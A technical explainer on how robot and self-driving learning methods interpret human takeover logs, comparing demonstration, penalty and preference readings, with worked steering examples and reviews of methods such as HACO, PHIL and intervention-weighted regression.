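# Reading a human takeover as a preference for the human's action over the agent's

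## What a takeover records and why it looks like a comparison

A takeover begins when a person supervising a robot or self-driving vehicle seizes control, and ends when they hand it back. Developers log takeovers and train on them because each one marks a point where the machine's behaviour fell short and usually also shows what a competent person did there. The software often keeps computing actions while the person is in charge, so the log can hold two actions for the same moment: the *human action*, which the person carried out, and the *displaced action*, which the software proposed but the machine did not carry out. Several training methods treat the two as the result of a choice and label the human action as the better one, although the log never records what the displaced action would have led to.

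### A car, an obstacle and some vocabulary

A car nears an obstacle in the middle of its lane. Steering is a single number, from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). Steering between 0.4 and 0.8 in either direction takes the car past safely. Steering less than that ends in a crash, and steering more sends the car off the road. The software proposes 0.1, a slight drift to the right. The supervisor grabs the wheel and steers −0.6.

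The *state*, s, is the description of the situation used to make a decision, which here consists of the car's position and speed and the obstacle's location. An *action*, a, is a command issued in that state, such as a steering value for the car or a list of joint commands for a robot arm. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in a given state. It gives each possible action a probability π(a|s) or, if it is deterministic, returns one action. The *agent* is the learning system that runs the policy. After each action, the world moves to a next state, s′.

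An action's quality depends on more than its immediate effect. Steering 0.1 does no immediate damage, but the car crashes a second later. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves through trial and numerical reward, accounts for later effects with the *action value* Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Formally, Q(s, a) is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁ is the reward one step later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If a designer rewarded the car for getting past the obstacle, Q(s, −0.6) would be high and Q(s, 0.1) low. Often nobody has written a reward that captures what people want, which is one reason to learn from takeovers.

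Many states permit more than one good action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) defines the optimal actions at a state as those a human teacher would not judge to need correcting, and calls a task multi-modal when these actions fall into separate regions. The car's acceptable actions fall into two such regions, from −0.8 to −0.4 and from 0.4 to 0.8, and the actions between them cause a crash.

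A takeover also needs a rule for who is in control. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, write this shared control as a switch I(s, a_n), where a_n is the agent's proposed action and a_h the human's:

executed action = a_n if I(s, a_n) = 0, and a_h if I(s, a_n) = 1.

The switch never blends the two commands. While the person holds the button, the car gets −0.6 and none of the 0.1. But writing the switch as a function of one state and one proposed action is a simplification. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, watched eight people supervise a simulated robot arm and found that they stepped in more often after progress had stalled for a while than in response to a single bad action.

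### What one logged step contains

When the supervisor steers, a complete log entry has four parts: the state s, the agent's displaced action a_n = 0.1, the human action a_h = −0.6, and the next state s′, in which the car is now a little to the left. Peng and colleagues store these entries separately from steps on which nobody intervened, which have only three parts because there is only one action to record.

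Current robot systems can routinely produce such logs. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) records at every time step what the robot observed, the command it executed, the action its policy proposed, and a label for who was in charge. The label marks each step as part of an original demonstration, an active takeover, the 15 frames just before a takeover, or autonomous running. A log that stored only executed commands would show the −0.6 but no proposed action to pair it with. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore calls for keeping proposed and executed actions separately identifiable throughout a takeover, and warns that the labels in real intervention logs may be partial.

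The next state needs more care than the other three entries because it results only from the human's action. The car moved left because the person steered left. The log doesn't show what state the agent's action, 0.1, would have produced. On a real road nobody can go back and find out because, as Peng and colleagues point out, replaying an action that may be dangerous is not feasible. Reinforcement learning normally estimates Q(s, a) from the reward at one step plus the value of the next state, but the agent's displaced action has no next state to use.

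It also limits what anyone can conclude from the log. The crash at 0.1 is an assumption of the example, and the log records only that the supervisor grabbed the wheel. A nervous supervisor who did so in front of a harmless shadow would leave an entry of the same form.

### Three readings of the same record

The most direct reading is that the human action is a *demonstration* to copy. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes this for driving, where the driver takes over in unsafe states and the corrective actions become training examples. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce recorded actions by minimising −log π(a_h|s), which falls as the policy gives the human action more probability. Intervention-weighted regression does the same with extra weight on the takeover steps, and neither method uses the agent's action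 that the human replaced.

Using only the human's action from a takeover works well in practice. Ai and colleagues retrained robot policies over four rounds of corrections, with a hundred corrected runs per task, and the robots' unaided success rate rose by an average of 68.3 percentage points across eight tasks. Adding a hundred ordinary demonstrations per task instead raised it by 32.7 points. Corrections alone are therefore a strong baseline for any method that also uses the agent's displaced action. But the experiment only compared corrections with more demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much the agent's proposed actions, recorded in the same logs, could have added.

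Copying treats the person's action, −0.6, as the exact target, so −0.5 counts as a small error and +0.6 as a large one, although all three get the car past. Li and colleagues object that human actions are often noisy or second-best, and that a flexible model trained on exact targets will reproduce the noise. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that real corrections are often suboptimal.

A takeover can also count as a *bad mark* for the agent. *MILE* (2025), a paper on modelling when people intervene, describes a method that assigns a negative reward to states where a takeover occurs and zero to all others. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the agent on these rewards. The person has to step in at the right times but does not have to steer well. In return, the mark gives the agent little information. The agent learns that it should not have arrived in front of the obstacle on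 that heading, but not that it should have steered left, let alone at −0.6. Some methods also use the periods without takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues cite work by Spencer and others that uses takeovers to constrain the learner's estimates of value and treats the absence of intervention as evidence that the agent was doing well enough.

The *comparison* reading uses both actions. For the entry above, it gives one *pair label*, which states that −0.6 is better than 0.1 at state s. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, say that work on corrections commonly assumes the person's behaviour is preferable to the robot behaviour it replaces. They add that this assumption is only relative, because the corrected behaviour may be an acceptable recovery from a bad position and still be far from what the person would have wanted to begin with.

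Reading a takeover as a comparison therefore requires a weaker assumption than reading it as a demonstration, because −0.6 only has to be a better steering value than 0.1, not the best of all values. The weaker assumption is useful when people steer imperfectly. The comparison also gives the agent information that a bare demonstration lacks, namely that the action its current policy favours was a poor one. Both advantages depend on the pair label being true, which no one can confirm from the log.

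### The choice model

People are not perfectly consistent, so methods that learn from comparisons usually attach a probability to each one. The standard model is

P(a_h preferred to a_n) = sigmoid(β[u(a_h) − u(a_n)]).

Here u(a) is the *utility* of an action, meaning how good the person thinks it is overall in the present state. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The positive coefficient β measures how reliably the person's choices follow their utilities. If the human action is better by one unit, the probability under the model that the person prefers it is about 73 per cent with β = 1 and more than 99 per cent with β = 5. As β approaches zero, this probability approaches one half. If the two actions have equal utility, it is one half for any β, because sigmoid(0) = 1/2.

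The formula is the two-option case of a more general one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the probability of choosing an option c from a set of options as e^(βu(c)) divided by the sum of e^(βu) over every option in the set. If the set contains only a_h and a_n, dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(βu(a_h)) gives the sigmoid. They state the model mainly for whole trajectories, but note that it also applies to single actions if the action value Q replaces u. Q is the natural choice for the car, because the harm from steering 0.1 comes a second later. They also derive the model by assuming that people settle for good enough. Among all ways of choosing whose expected result falls short of the best by a fixed amount, the model is the most random one. A larger permitted shortfall means a smaller β. As β grows without limit, the model becomes the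 constraint u(a_h) ≥ u(a_n).

The formula depends only on the difference between the utilities. Adding ten to both leaves the result unchanged, as does doubling every utility while halving β, so comparisons alone cannot determine the zero point or the scale of u. Some authors replace the sigmoid with another curve of similar shape. Wang and Fitzgerald use the cumulative normal distribution, with a noise parameter that has the same effect when increased as β has when decreased.

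Training estimates the unknown utilities from the recorded choices by looking for utilities that would have made those choices likely. The usual *preference loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability above, and it falls as the learned score for the human action rises relative to the score for the displaced one.

### Where the comparison reading came from

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) formalized the idea that a correction is an improvement but not necessarily the ideal, before robot learning took it up. It studied systems such as search engines, which receive a query x and present a ranking y. The user responds with a better ranking ȳ, often without meaning to teach the system. If the engine shows documents A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the system can infer that the user would have preferred B, D, A, C. Shivaswamy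 and Joachims assumed that U(x, ȳ) > U(x, y), where U is the user's utility, but not that ȳ is the best possible ranking. They stressed that one of the two options comes from the user, whereas in the closest earlier framework the algorithm picks both. A takeover has the same structure, and they suggested personal robotics as a possible application.

Their learning rule describes each ranking by a list of features and shifts the learner's weights towards the features of ȳ and away from those of y. They proved that if each correction closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap between what the system offered and the best possible result, the average shortfall from the best shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. Corrections that close less of the gap add a penalty that depends on how far they fall short of that fraction. So a learner can approach the best behaviour without seeing an example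 of it, provided the corrections are improvements.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked that proviso, with records of 16 students answering questions through Google. They used human assessors' rankings of the results to score both the original ranking and the one inferred from clicks. The inferred ranking was strictly better for about 60 per cent of queries and strictly worse for about 10 per cent. For most of the rest, the clicks implied no change. The check was possible because a rejected ranking can still be graded afterwards, whereas a displaced steering command leaves nothing to grade.

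A similar rule appears in robotics. Controllers had traditionally treated a push on a robot arm as a disturbance, so the arm gave way and then returned to its planned path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that such a push carries information about the task. If a robot carries a mug too high above a table and a person presses the arm down, the robot should adjust its objective and carry the mug lower from then on. Their method extends the push into a complete corrected trajectory, then moves the weights of the robot's objective towards the features of the corrected path and away from those of the original one. This is the same subtraction as in coactive learning, as Bajcsy and colleagues note. In their user study with a seven-jointed arm, people spent less effort and less time correcting a robot that learned in this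 way than one that returned to its planned path.

Unlike in the steering case, a person pushing a robot arm acts at the same time as the robot. Their forces add, so the robot's command still affects the motion, whereas a takeover with a switch removes the agent's command. The original path in the arm study is also a plan for the whole movement, while the takeover log contains a proposal for one moment.

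Jeon and colleagues then brought these and other kinds of feedback under one scheme, which treats any human signal as a roughly rational choice from a set of options. Kinds of feedback differ largely in which options the person is assumed to have had. A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. An improved trajectory is a choice between the robot's version and the person's.

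Applied to the car, the scheme shows that the readings disagree about which options the driver was choosing among. Copying −0.6 assumes that the driver picked it from the whole range of steering values. The bad mark assumes a choice between stepping in and staying out. The pair label assumes that the driver weighed −0.6 against 0.1, but a driver in a hurry never sees 0.1 and may have been thinking only of getting clear of the obstacle. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, when nobody observes the set of options, the learner may assume the wrong set and infer the wrong reward.

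Wang and Fitzgerald have since applied the comparison reading to 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm during pick-and-place trials. They learned a value function from pairs that rank the corrected motion above the robot's planned continuation, and tested how well it could identify the location the person was aiming for. They measured the divergence between the inferred and true distributions of goals, where zero is a perfect match. Using one pair per whole trajectory gave 0.70, and using pairs taken at matching moments along the two trajectories gave 0.07. Training also used the true goals as targets, so these results do not come from the pairs alone. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot.

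## How the pair of actions is built from the log

A takeover usually lasts many time steps. Peng and colleagues trained driving agents in two simulators that run at ten steps per second and a third that runs at thirty. A supervisor who holds the wheel for three seconds therefore leaves 30 or 90 log entries, each with the human's action and the agent action it displaced. The developer has to decide which entries to count as comparisons, and this affects both the number of pairs and how many of their labels are true.

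### The first step or every step

The simplest rule turns every step of the takeover into a pair. Peng and colleagues use this rule, as do Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) in *OHP-RL*, a method for training real robot arms, where they describe the displaced action as "explicitly rejected" at the time of the intervention. In one of Peng and colleagues' driving experiments, the rule produced about 14,600 pairs from 40,000 steps, one for each step when a person was in control.

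The alternative is to use only the first step of each takeover, because that is the only step whose state resulted from the agent's own driving. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) combines the two rules in a method called HACO, which trains a learned score to rank the human action above the displaced one at every step of a takeover but penalizes the agent for causing the takeover only at the first step. Building the pairs from the first step alone would discard most of the data. If each takeover had lasted three seconds, the 14,600 steps would yield fewer than 500 pairs.

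From the second step of a takeover on, the agent proposes actions at states that the human's driving produced. Suppose the human has steered the car left of the obstacle and now steers 0.2 to straighten it. The agent, which would never have brought the car here, proposes 0.1. Both commands may be fine, but the every-step rule labels 0.1 as worse.

The argument for the rule is that the person could have let go of the wheel and didn't, but people also keep hold of a wheel for reasons unrelated to the agent's current proposal, such as wanting to finish a manoeuvre. Peng and colleagues advised their participants to keep full control for the first one or two episodes. If the same rule applies to those episodes, the log fills with "rejected" proposals from a time when nobody was considering whether to let the agent drive. Most of these labels are probably true, since a barely trained network steers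 badly, but nobody judged the proposals. If the policy is not yet initialised, Mo and colleagues draw the worse action at random from the whole range, so the pair contains an action that no agent proposed.

If the agent keeps learning during collection, a stored proposal may also no longer reflect what the policy would do. Mo and colleagues therefore draw a fresh action from the current policy at the same state, and reduce the pair's influence if the learned value of that action is at least as high as that of the human's action. The outdated pair is still correct, since −0.6 is still better than 0.1 in front of the obstacle, but the agent learns little from it once it has stopped proposing 0.1.

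### The delay between the alarm and the takeover

If only the first step of each takeover is used, the accuracy of the labels depends heavily on timing. Suppose the agent steers 0.1 at step 0, and the supervisor needs 0.6 seconds to notice, decide and grab the wheel. At ten steps per second, the takeover begins at step 6. By then the agent has started to swerve by itself and proposes −0.5. The log pairs the human's −0.6 with the agent's −0.5, and the label marks the agent's action as worse even though both are acceptable. The 0.1 that alarmed the supervisor was logged six steps earlier, when there was no human action to pair it with.

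Li and colleagues call this a temporal mismatch and warn that it can mark as faulty the very action with which the agent was saving itself. They soften HACO's penalty accordingly. It is

C(s, a_n) = 1 − cos(θ),

where θ is the angle between the agent's and the human's action, each treated as an arrow whose coordinates are steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. If the supervisor steers −0.6 and brakes at −0.5, an agent that proposed steering 0.1 and accelerating at 0.5 pays about 1.78. An agent that was already steering −0.5 and braking at −0.4 pays almost nothing.

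When HACO used a flat penalty of 1 for every takeover instead of one based on the angle, the trained car never left its starting point. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later driving study, found the same. Both papers suggest mistimed takeovers as the cause, though neither compares the timing of takeovers with the timing of errors. A supervisor also has little reason to take over from a car that is standing still, so a flat penalty might produce this result even with perfect timing. The angle adjusts only the penalty, not HACO's ranking of the human's action above the agent's, so the pair of −0.6 and −0.5 still enters training at full strength.

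Part of the delay comes from the recording. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined takeovers from driver-assistance systems on real roads. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with a recorded brake or steering action, the driver began that action while the system was still active. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, which is less than one step in a log with ten steps per second. This lead is the time between moving the controls and the logged change of control, so it excludes the time a driver needs to notice a problem.

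Knowing a person's exact reaction time would not always reveal which action to blame, because people often step in over stalled progress rather than a single bad action. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored the actions in their data with a value function trained on the task's true reward. Relative to the best available action, the agent's action scored nearly the same in states where people took over as in states where they didn't. When a person takes over after a stall, the first agent action they replace is typically no worse than many they had let pass.

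Some methods use the actions logged before the takeover instead. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, label the last ten actions the robot executed before each takeover as undesirable. They do not use pairs, because a robot cannot return to an earlier state to try a second action. Their training loss needs only a good or bad label for each action. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) puts the samples just before a takeover in a separate class and minimises their influence on imitation, but does not train the robot to avoid them.

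Looking back includes the 0.1, but also actions that did no harm. In the example, a window of ten steps before the takeover runs from step −4 to step 5, which includes the agent's late swerve and four steps from before the alarm. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes this problem in general. Slower supervisors require a longer window, which contains more safe actions, and other unsafe actions occur in runs where nobody intervenes.

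### Whether anyone compared the two actions

The every-step rule would be easier to defend if the person had seen the agent's proposed action and rejected it. In most of the experiments by Peng and colleagues, people could not see the proposed action. According to an appendix to their paper, they displayed it only in MiniGrid, a simple grid world in which an agent walks through rooms and opens doors. There, people could look at both the state and the proposed action when deciding whether to take over or hand back control. In the driving tasks, they write, people would not have had time to observe the agent's actions even if the screen had displayed them. Each proposed action in those tasks is current for at most a tenth of a second.

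The drivers saw how the car behaved, not what the agent proposed. Before a takeover, they watched the car drift to the right and could infer something about the agent's recent commands. Once they had the wheel, they controlled the car, and the agent's proposals had no visible effect. In the middle of a takeover, the log might record that the person steered −0.6 and that the software computed something else. A label that turns these two facts into a preference describes one the person never formed. The label may still be correct, as it would be if the proposal led to a crash. But that depends on how good the proposal was, and the person's choice adds hardly any evidence about that.

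A preview can close some of this gap. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, draw the agent's expected path on the screen, and the person takes over if the path leads to trouble. This takeover is *proactive*, because the person responds to planned motion before the expected error, whereas in a *reactive* takeover the person responds to actual motion. A preview also helps with delay, because the person has time to react while the car is still in a safe position.

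The previewed path is not quite the agent's plan, however. It shows where the car would go if the agent repeated its current action for ten steps, whereas the real agent would choose anew at each step. The display also refreshes only once every ten steps, or once a second, while the algorithm draws a new agent action at every step of the takeover and labels it worse. At least nine in ten of the labelled proposals therefore never had a preview of their own. (Cai and colleagues also attach each pair to predicted future states, where nobody has acted at all.)

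### Action chunks and PHIL's pairing rule

A single action is so short that a person could hardly judge it even on a display. Many current robot policies output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. Comparing chunks brings the pair closer to a movement of a second or more, which a person can judge. Chunks also make the pair harder to build, because the person doesn't supply one and the developer has to assemble it from the actions that the robot executed.

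In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine chunks with a preview in a method called PHIL, which they tested on four real manipulation tasks. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the real workspace. The robot executes 20 actions per second. Each prediction contains H = 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of motion, and the software queries the policy for a new prediction every B = 10 steps. It keeps to this schedule during a takeover, so the operator sees a new plan from the current state every half second. The policy stays fixed throughout collection, so its stored proposals do not go out of date during that time.

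The pairing rule has four parts:

- Every prediction made during the takeover is a candidate for the worse side of a pair.
- The better side is the sequence of the next H actions that the robot executed from the same state, whoever commanded them.
- The prediction on display when the operator lets go counts as accepted, and the rule drops it from the candidates.
- A pair survives only if the recording contains all H executed actions.

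Suppose a takeover lasts 45 steps, or 2.25 seconds, and starts exactly on a query. The operator commands steps 0 to 44, and the policy takes back control at step 45 and keeps it. The takeover contains five queries, and the rule drops the last one, which leaves four pairs.

| Query at step | Executed actions on the better side | By the operator | By the policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–29 | 30 | 0 | pair |
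| 10 | 10–39 | 30 | 0 | pair |
| 20 | 20–49 | 25 | 5 | pair |
| 30 | 30–59 | 15 | 15 | pair |
| 40 | none | – | – | dropped as accepted |

If the takeover had started three steps after a query, it would have contained only four queries and produced three pairs. The windows of the four pairs here overlap, so the pairs are not four separate pieces of evidence. Each action from steps 20 to 39 appears in three of the windows.

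The "human" side of the last two pairs contains 5 and 15 policy actions, respectively. With these settings, the last pair of a takeover always contains between 10 and 19 policy actions, unless the operator intervenes again soon afterwards. In a takeover of 11 steps, the only pair has 11 human actions and 19 policy actions. Jiang and colleagues allow this deliberately so that takeovers shorter than 30 steps can contribute pairs. The choice is also defensible because the operator had approved the displayed plan before letting go. But the label then treats as the human's a movement that the policy partly produced, and whether the label is correct depends on how the whole continuation turned out.

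The worse side of the pair is a prediction of 30 actions. When the policy is in control, the robot executes only the first 10 before a new prediction replaces the rest, so the last 20 would never have run as predicted, even without a takeover. But the operator sees all 30 in the headset, and may take over because of actions late in the prediction that the policy would have revised half a second later.

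PHIL comes much closer to a real comparison than the driving experiments, because the operator was at least shown every labelled chunk. But Jiang and colleagues still infer rejection from the operator keeping hold of the controls. The log looks the same whether the operator looked at the plan and found it bad or ignored the preview while concentrating on a grasp. The operator most clearly rejected the plan that prompted the takeover, but that plan never becomes the worse side of a pair, because the rule includes only queries made after the takeover began.

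Reaction delay also matters when the operator releases the trigger. In the worked case, the operator lets go at step 45, a quarter of a second after the plan from step 40 appeared. That is very little time to inspect a path in three dimensions, approve it and release the trigger. The operator more likely decided based on the plan from step 30, which had been visible for half a second before the new one replaced it. The rule would then drop the wrong prediction and label the plan that led the operator to hand back control as worse.

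## Copying the human's action with extra weight: intervention-weighted regression

A method that never uses the displaced action avoids the difficulties of pairing. The simplest such method clones the person's actions from the steps where they had control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed it for driving in *HG-DAgger*, as a variant of DAgger, an older procedure in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches. At every time step, DAgger chooses at random, with a set probability, whether the car obeys the expert or the learner. Kelly and colleagues argued that people steer badly this way because the car seems to respond late to their steering. In HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), the person takes the wheel when the car looks unsafe and keeps it until they hand it back, and the method adds only their actions from those stretches to the training set. On a simulated two-lane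 road with parked cars to avoid, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain cloning, judged by how often the car left the road or hit something.

HG-DAgger discards everything the agent did on its own. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) objected that a policy retrained without its own steps may change a lot between rounds and start failing in new places. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps the agent's steps and gives the takeover steps more weight.

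### The algorithm

Mandlekar and colleagues designed the method for robot arms. Many manipulation tasks contain what they call bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a narrow range of actions works. People tend to take over as the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and to let go once it is through, so the timing of a takeover indicates which actions matter most. The procedure is:

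1. Train a first policy on a small set of complete demonstrations.
2. Run the policy while an operator watches and takes over where necessary. Record every executed action, with a flag for who commanded it.
3. Add the takeover steps to one dataset, D_I, and the agent's own steps to another, D_R.
4. Draw half of each training batch from D_I and half from D_R, and train the policy to reproduce the actions in both.
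5. Repeat from step 2 with the new policy.

For a policy that outputs a single action π(s), the loss in step 4 is the average over the batch of

‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²,

where (s_I, a_I) comes from D_I and (s_R, a_R) from D_R. This is ordinary behaviour cloning on a rebalanced dataset. The initial demonstrations count among the samples that are not takeovers.

The half-and-half rule gives each takeover sample a weight of α = |D_R|/|D_I| relative to each non-takeover sample. With 1,000 takeover samples and 9,000 others, a batch of 100 contains 50 of each kind. Each takeover sample appears an expected 50/1,000 = 0.05 times per batch and each other sample 50/9,000 ≈ 0.0056 times, so a takeover sample counts nine times as much. With 3,000 takeover samples and the same 9,000 others, it would count only three times as much. Because the weight depends only on the sizes of the two datasets,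 a takeover that prevented a crash gets the same α as one that corrected a slight wobble.

Mandlekar and colleagues justify keeping the agent's steps by treating the operator as the curator of a dataset. Let q be the distribution of trajectories τ in that dataset, R(τ) the total reward of a trajectory and p_π(τ) the probability that the current policy produces it. Operator and learner then take turns to increase

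E_q[log R(τ) + log p_π(τ) − log q(τ)].

The operator improves q by taking over, and the learner adjusts π to make the trajectories in q likely. The last two terms together penalise a dataset that differs greatly from what the policy does, which is a reason to keep the agent's steps in the dataset. Mandlekar and colleagues chose the equal split because it worked well across their datasets without tuning, not because the derivation yields it.

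### What happens to the displaced action

Peng and colleagues write that intervention-weighted regression "does not suppress undesired actions", and the loss is consistent with this. On a takeover step, a_I is the human action, and the displaced action appears in neither term. The log must contain executed actions and a flag, but it need not contain the displaced action. The method therefore has no pair of actions to compare. Human steps get more weight than agent steps across the whole dataset, but no part of the loss ranks −0.6 above 0.1 in front of the obstacle.

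The displaced action can still become less likely, because probabilities sum to one. If a policy chooses from a finite list of actions by giving each a score, a training step on −log π(a_h|s) lowers the score of every alternative in proportion to its current probability, so the alternative the agent was most likely to take drops the most. But only data from takeovers has this effect, and training on the agent's own actions can cancel it.

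Suppose the agent steers 0.1 for six steps before the supervisor reacts and steers −0.6, and the seven states look so alike that the policy gives one output x for all of them. With α = 9, training on these samples minimises

9(x + 0.6)² + 6(x − 0.1)²,

and the best x is (−5.4 + 0.6)/15 = −0.32. That is too little to clear the obstacle. Without the extra weight, x would be exactly 0, so the weight helps, but not enough. A policy that outputs probabilities would steer −0.6 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4. A network that could tell the seven states apart would do better in one sense, since it would swerve at the seventh, but it would first learn to drift right for six steps as the agent did. An action that a person displaces in one state, and leaves alone in similar ones, is still a target for imitation.

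An advantage of positive-only training is that it cannot wrongly mark an action as bad. When a late takeover replaces a sound −0.5 with −0.6, as in the earlier example, intervention-weighted regression only moves the policy towards −0.6, which does no harm. If the agent proposes +0.6 to pass on the right and the supervisor prefers to pass on the left, no sample marks the right-hand route as bad, and runs in which the agent passed on the right without interruption remain in training as good examples. The method also needs no rule for deciding which of the agent's replaced proposals count as rejected.

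### The original experiments

Mandlekar and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on a simulated arm. The policies were small recurrent networks that received object positions instead of camera images. Remote operators watched a video stream in a web browser and took over by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. In the threading task, the arm had to push a rod through a ring that shifted if the rod struck it. In the coffee task, it had to pick up a pod, insert it and close the lid. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and ran three rounds of corrections. Each round ended when the takeover samples reached about a third the size of the initial dataset. A baseline policy received the same amount of extra human data in the form of complete demonstrations.

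One operator supplied the threading data. The first policy succeeded in 58.0 per cent of attempts. Full demonstrations raised this to 76.7 per cent, HG-DAgger to 75.3 and intervention-weighted regression to 87.3. On the coffee task, the corresponding averages over three operators were 52.0, 64.9, 69.6 and 87.5 per cent.

A better policy also collects better data, so Mandlekar and colleagues retrained every method on each of the other methods' threading data. The table gives success rates in per cent.

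| Training method | Data from HG-DAgger | Data from the unweighted variant | Data from the weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger: takeover steps only | 75.3 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| Unweighted variant: all steps, no extra weight | 80.0 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3 | 84.7 | 87.3 |

Keeping the agent's steps added between 2.7 and 4.7 points, and the extra weight added between 1.3 and 10 points. Standard deviations across three training runs ranged from about one to eight points, so the smaller gains could be noise. Keeping the agent's steps, including its mistakes, seems to have helped on this task.

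### Successors that change the weights

An obvious fix is to stop copying the steps that led to a takeover. *Robot Learning on the Job* describes a scheme that gives zero weight to the 15 actions before each takeover, a window that matched its operator's average reaction time of two seconds. Takeovers again make up half of the training distribution, but demonstrations keep their natural share. Suppose the 9,000 other samples are 2,000 demonstrations, 500 steps just before takeovers and 6,500 ordinary agent steps. Relative to uniform sampling, a takeover sample then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, a demonstration 1, an ordinary agent step 0.3/0.65 ≈ 0.46 and a step just before a takeover 0. In the steering example, the six samples of 0.1 drop out and the fitted value is −0.6, although an identical 0.1 from an uninterrupted run would stay in.

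This scheme beat intervention-weighted regression on two simulated and two real tasks. On the simulated tasks, success peaked when the share of takeovers was one half, which gives the equal split some support.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, weight the agent's steps individually. They train two estimates, one of the chance that the task will succeed and one of the number of steps remaining. An agent step from a successful run gets a weight between 0 and 2, depending on how the two estimates change. Steps from failed runs get 0, and takeover steps get 1. If a run succeeds after a takeover, only the agent's steps after the last takeover get credit for the outcome, because crediting the whole run would reinforce the mistakes that made the takeover necessary.

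On three two-armed tasks with soft objects, the method raised success from 36, 44 and 12 per cent to 60, 78 and 22 per cent in the first phase of training. When Fang and colleagues later applied the learned weights to takeover steps as well, they averaged about 1.0, 1.1 and 0.95, so a flat weight of 1 was about right. A baseline trained on half demonstrations and half takeovers, with no agent steps, did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone on two of the three tasks. Fang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the states in which people intervene.

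A still newer method, from *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), sets the weights without considering who was in control. It links recorded states that look alike into a graph and finds the shortest recorded route from each state to success. An action chunk gets more weight the more it shortens that route, and none if it makes no progress or slips back too far on the way. On one assembly task, the agent's steps before takeovers received on average 0.42 times the weight of normal steps. They were therefore worse than usual, as one would expect before a takeover, but many still advanced the task and would have been discarded under a blanket weight of zero.

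### Marking corrections as high-advantage data

A weight can make a bad action count for less, but it can't turn the action into an example of what to avoid. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, use a label for this. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A second network, V, estimates the number of steps left until success, as a negative number. The *advantage* of an action measures how much better events went after it than V had predicted:

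A = r₀ + r₁ + … + r₄₉ + V(o₅₀) − V(o₀),

where o₀ is the robot's observation at the time of the action, o₅₀ its observation 50 steps later, and each ordinary step has a reward of −1. If V first predicts 400 remaining steps and predicts 300 after 50 steps, the advantage before rescaling is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50.

Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" as an extra input, and the others get "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own runs counts as positive. The policy learns to reproduce every action given its label, and at deployment it always receives the positive label. Training can therefore include poor actions without directing the deployed robot to imitate them.

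Amin and colleagues label every human correction positive without applying this test. They call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always provide good corrective actions, but they concede that taking over is disruptive, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections are better at fixing large mistakes than at improving subtler things such as speed.

The displaced action is missing here too, because its advantage depends on what would have followed it. The steps the agent executed before a takeover do get a label, but the 50 steps can run into the takeover. The person's rescue may then raise the advantage of the mistake before it. Fang and colleagues criticise the method for not handling this change of control explicitly.

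On a box-assembly task, two rounds, each with 600 autonomous runs and 360 runs with takeovers, doubled the number of boxes completed per hour. Amin and colleagues also compared their labels with advantage-weighted regression, which turns the same advantages into weights. The robot trained with labels was much faster. That comparison used laundry folding, where the robot's runs included no human corrections, so it supports using labels over weights for the agent's own data but doesn't test the forced label.

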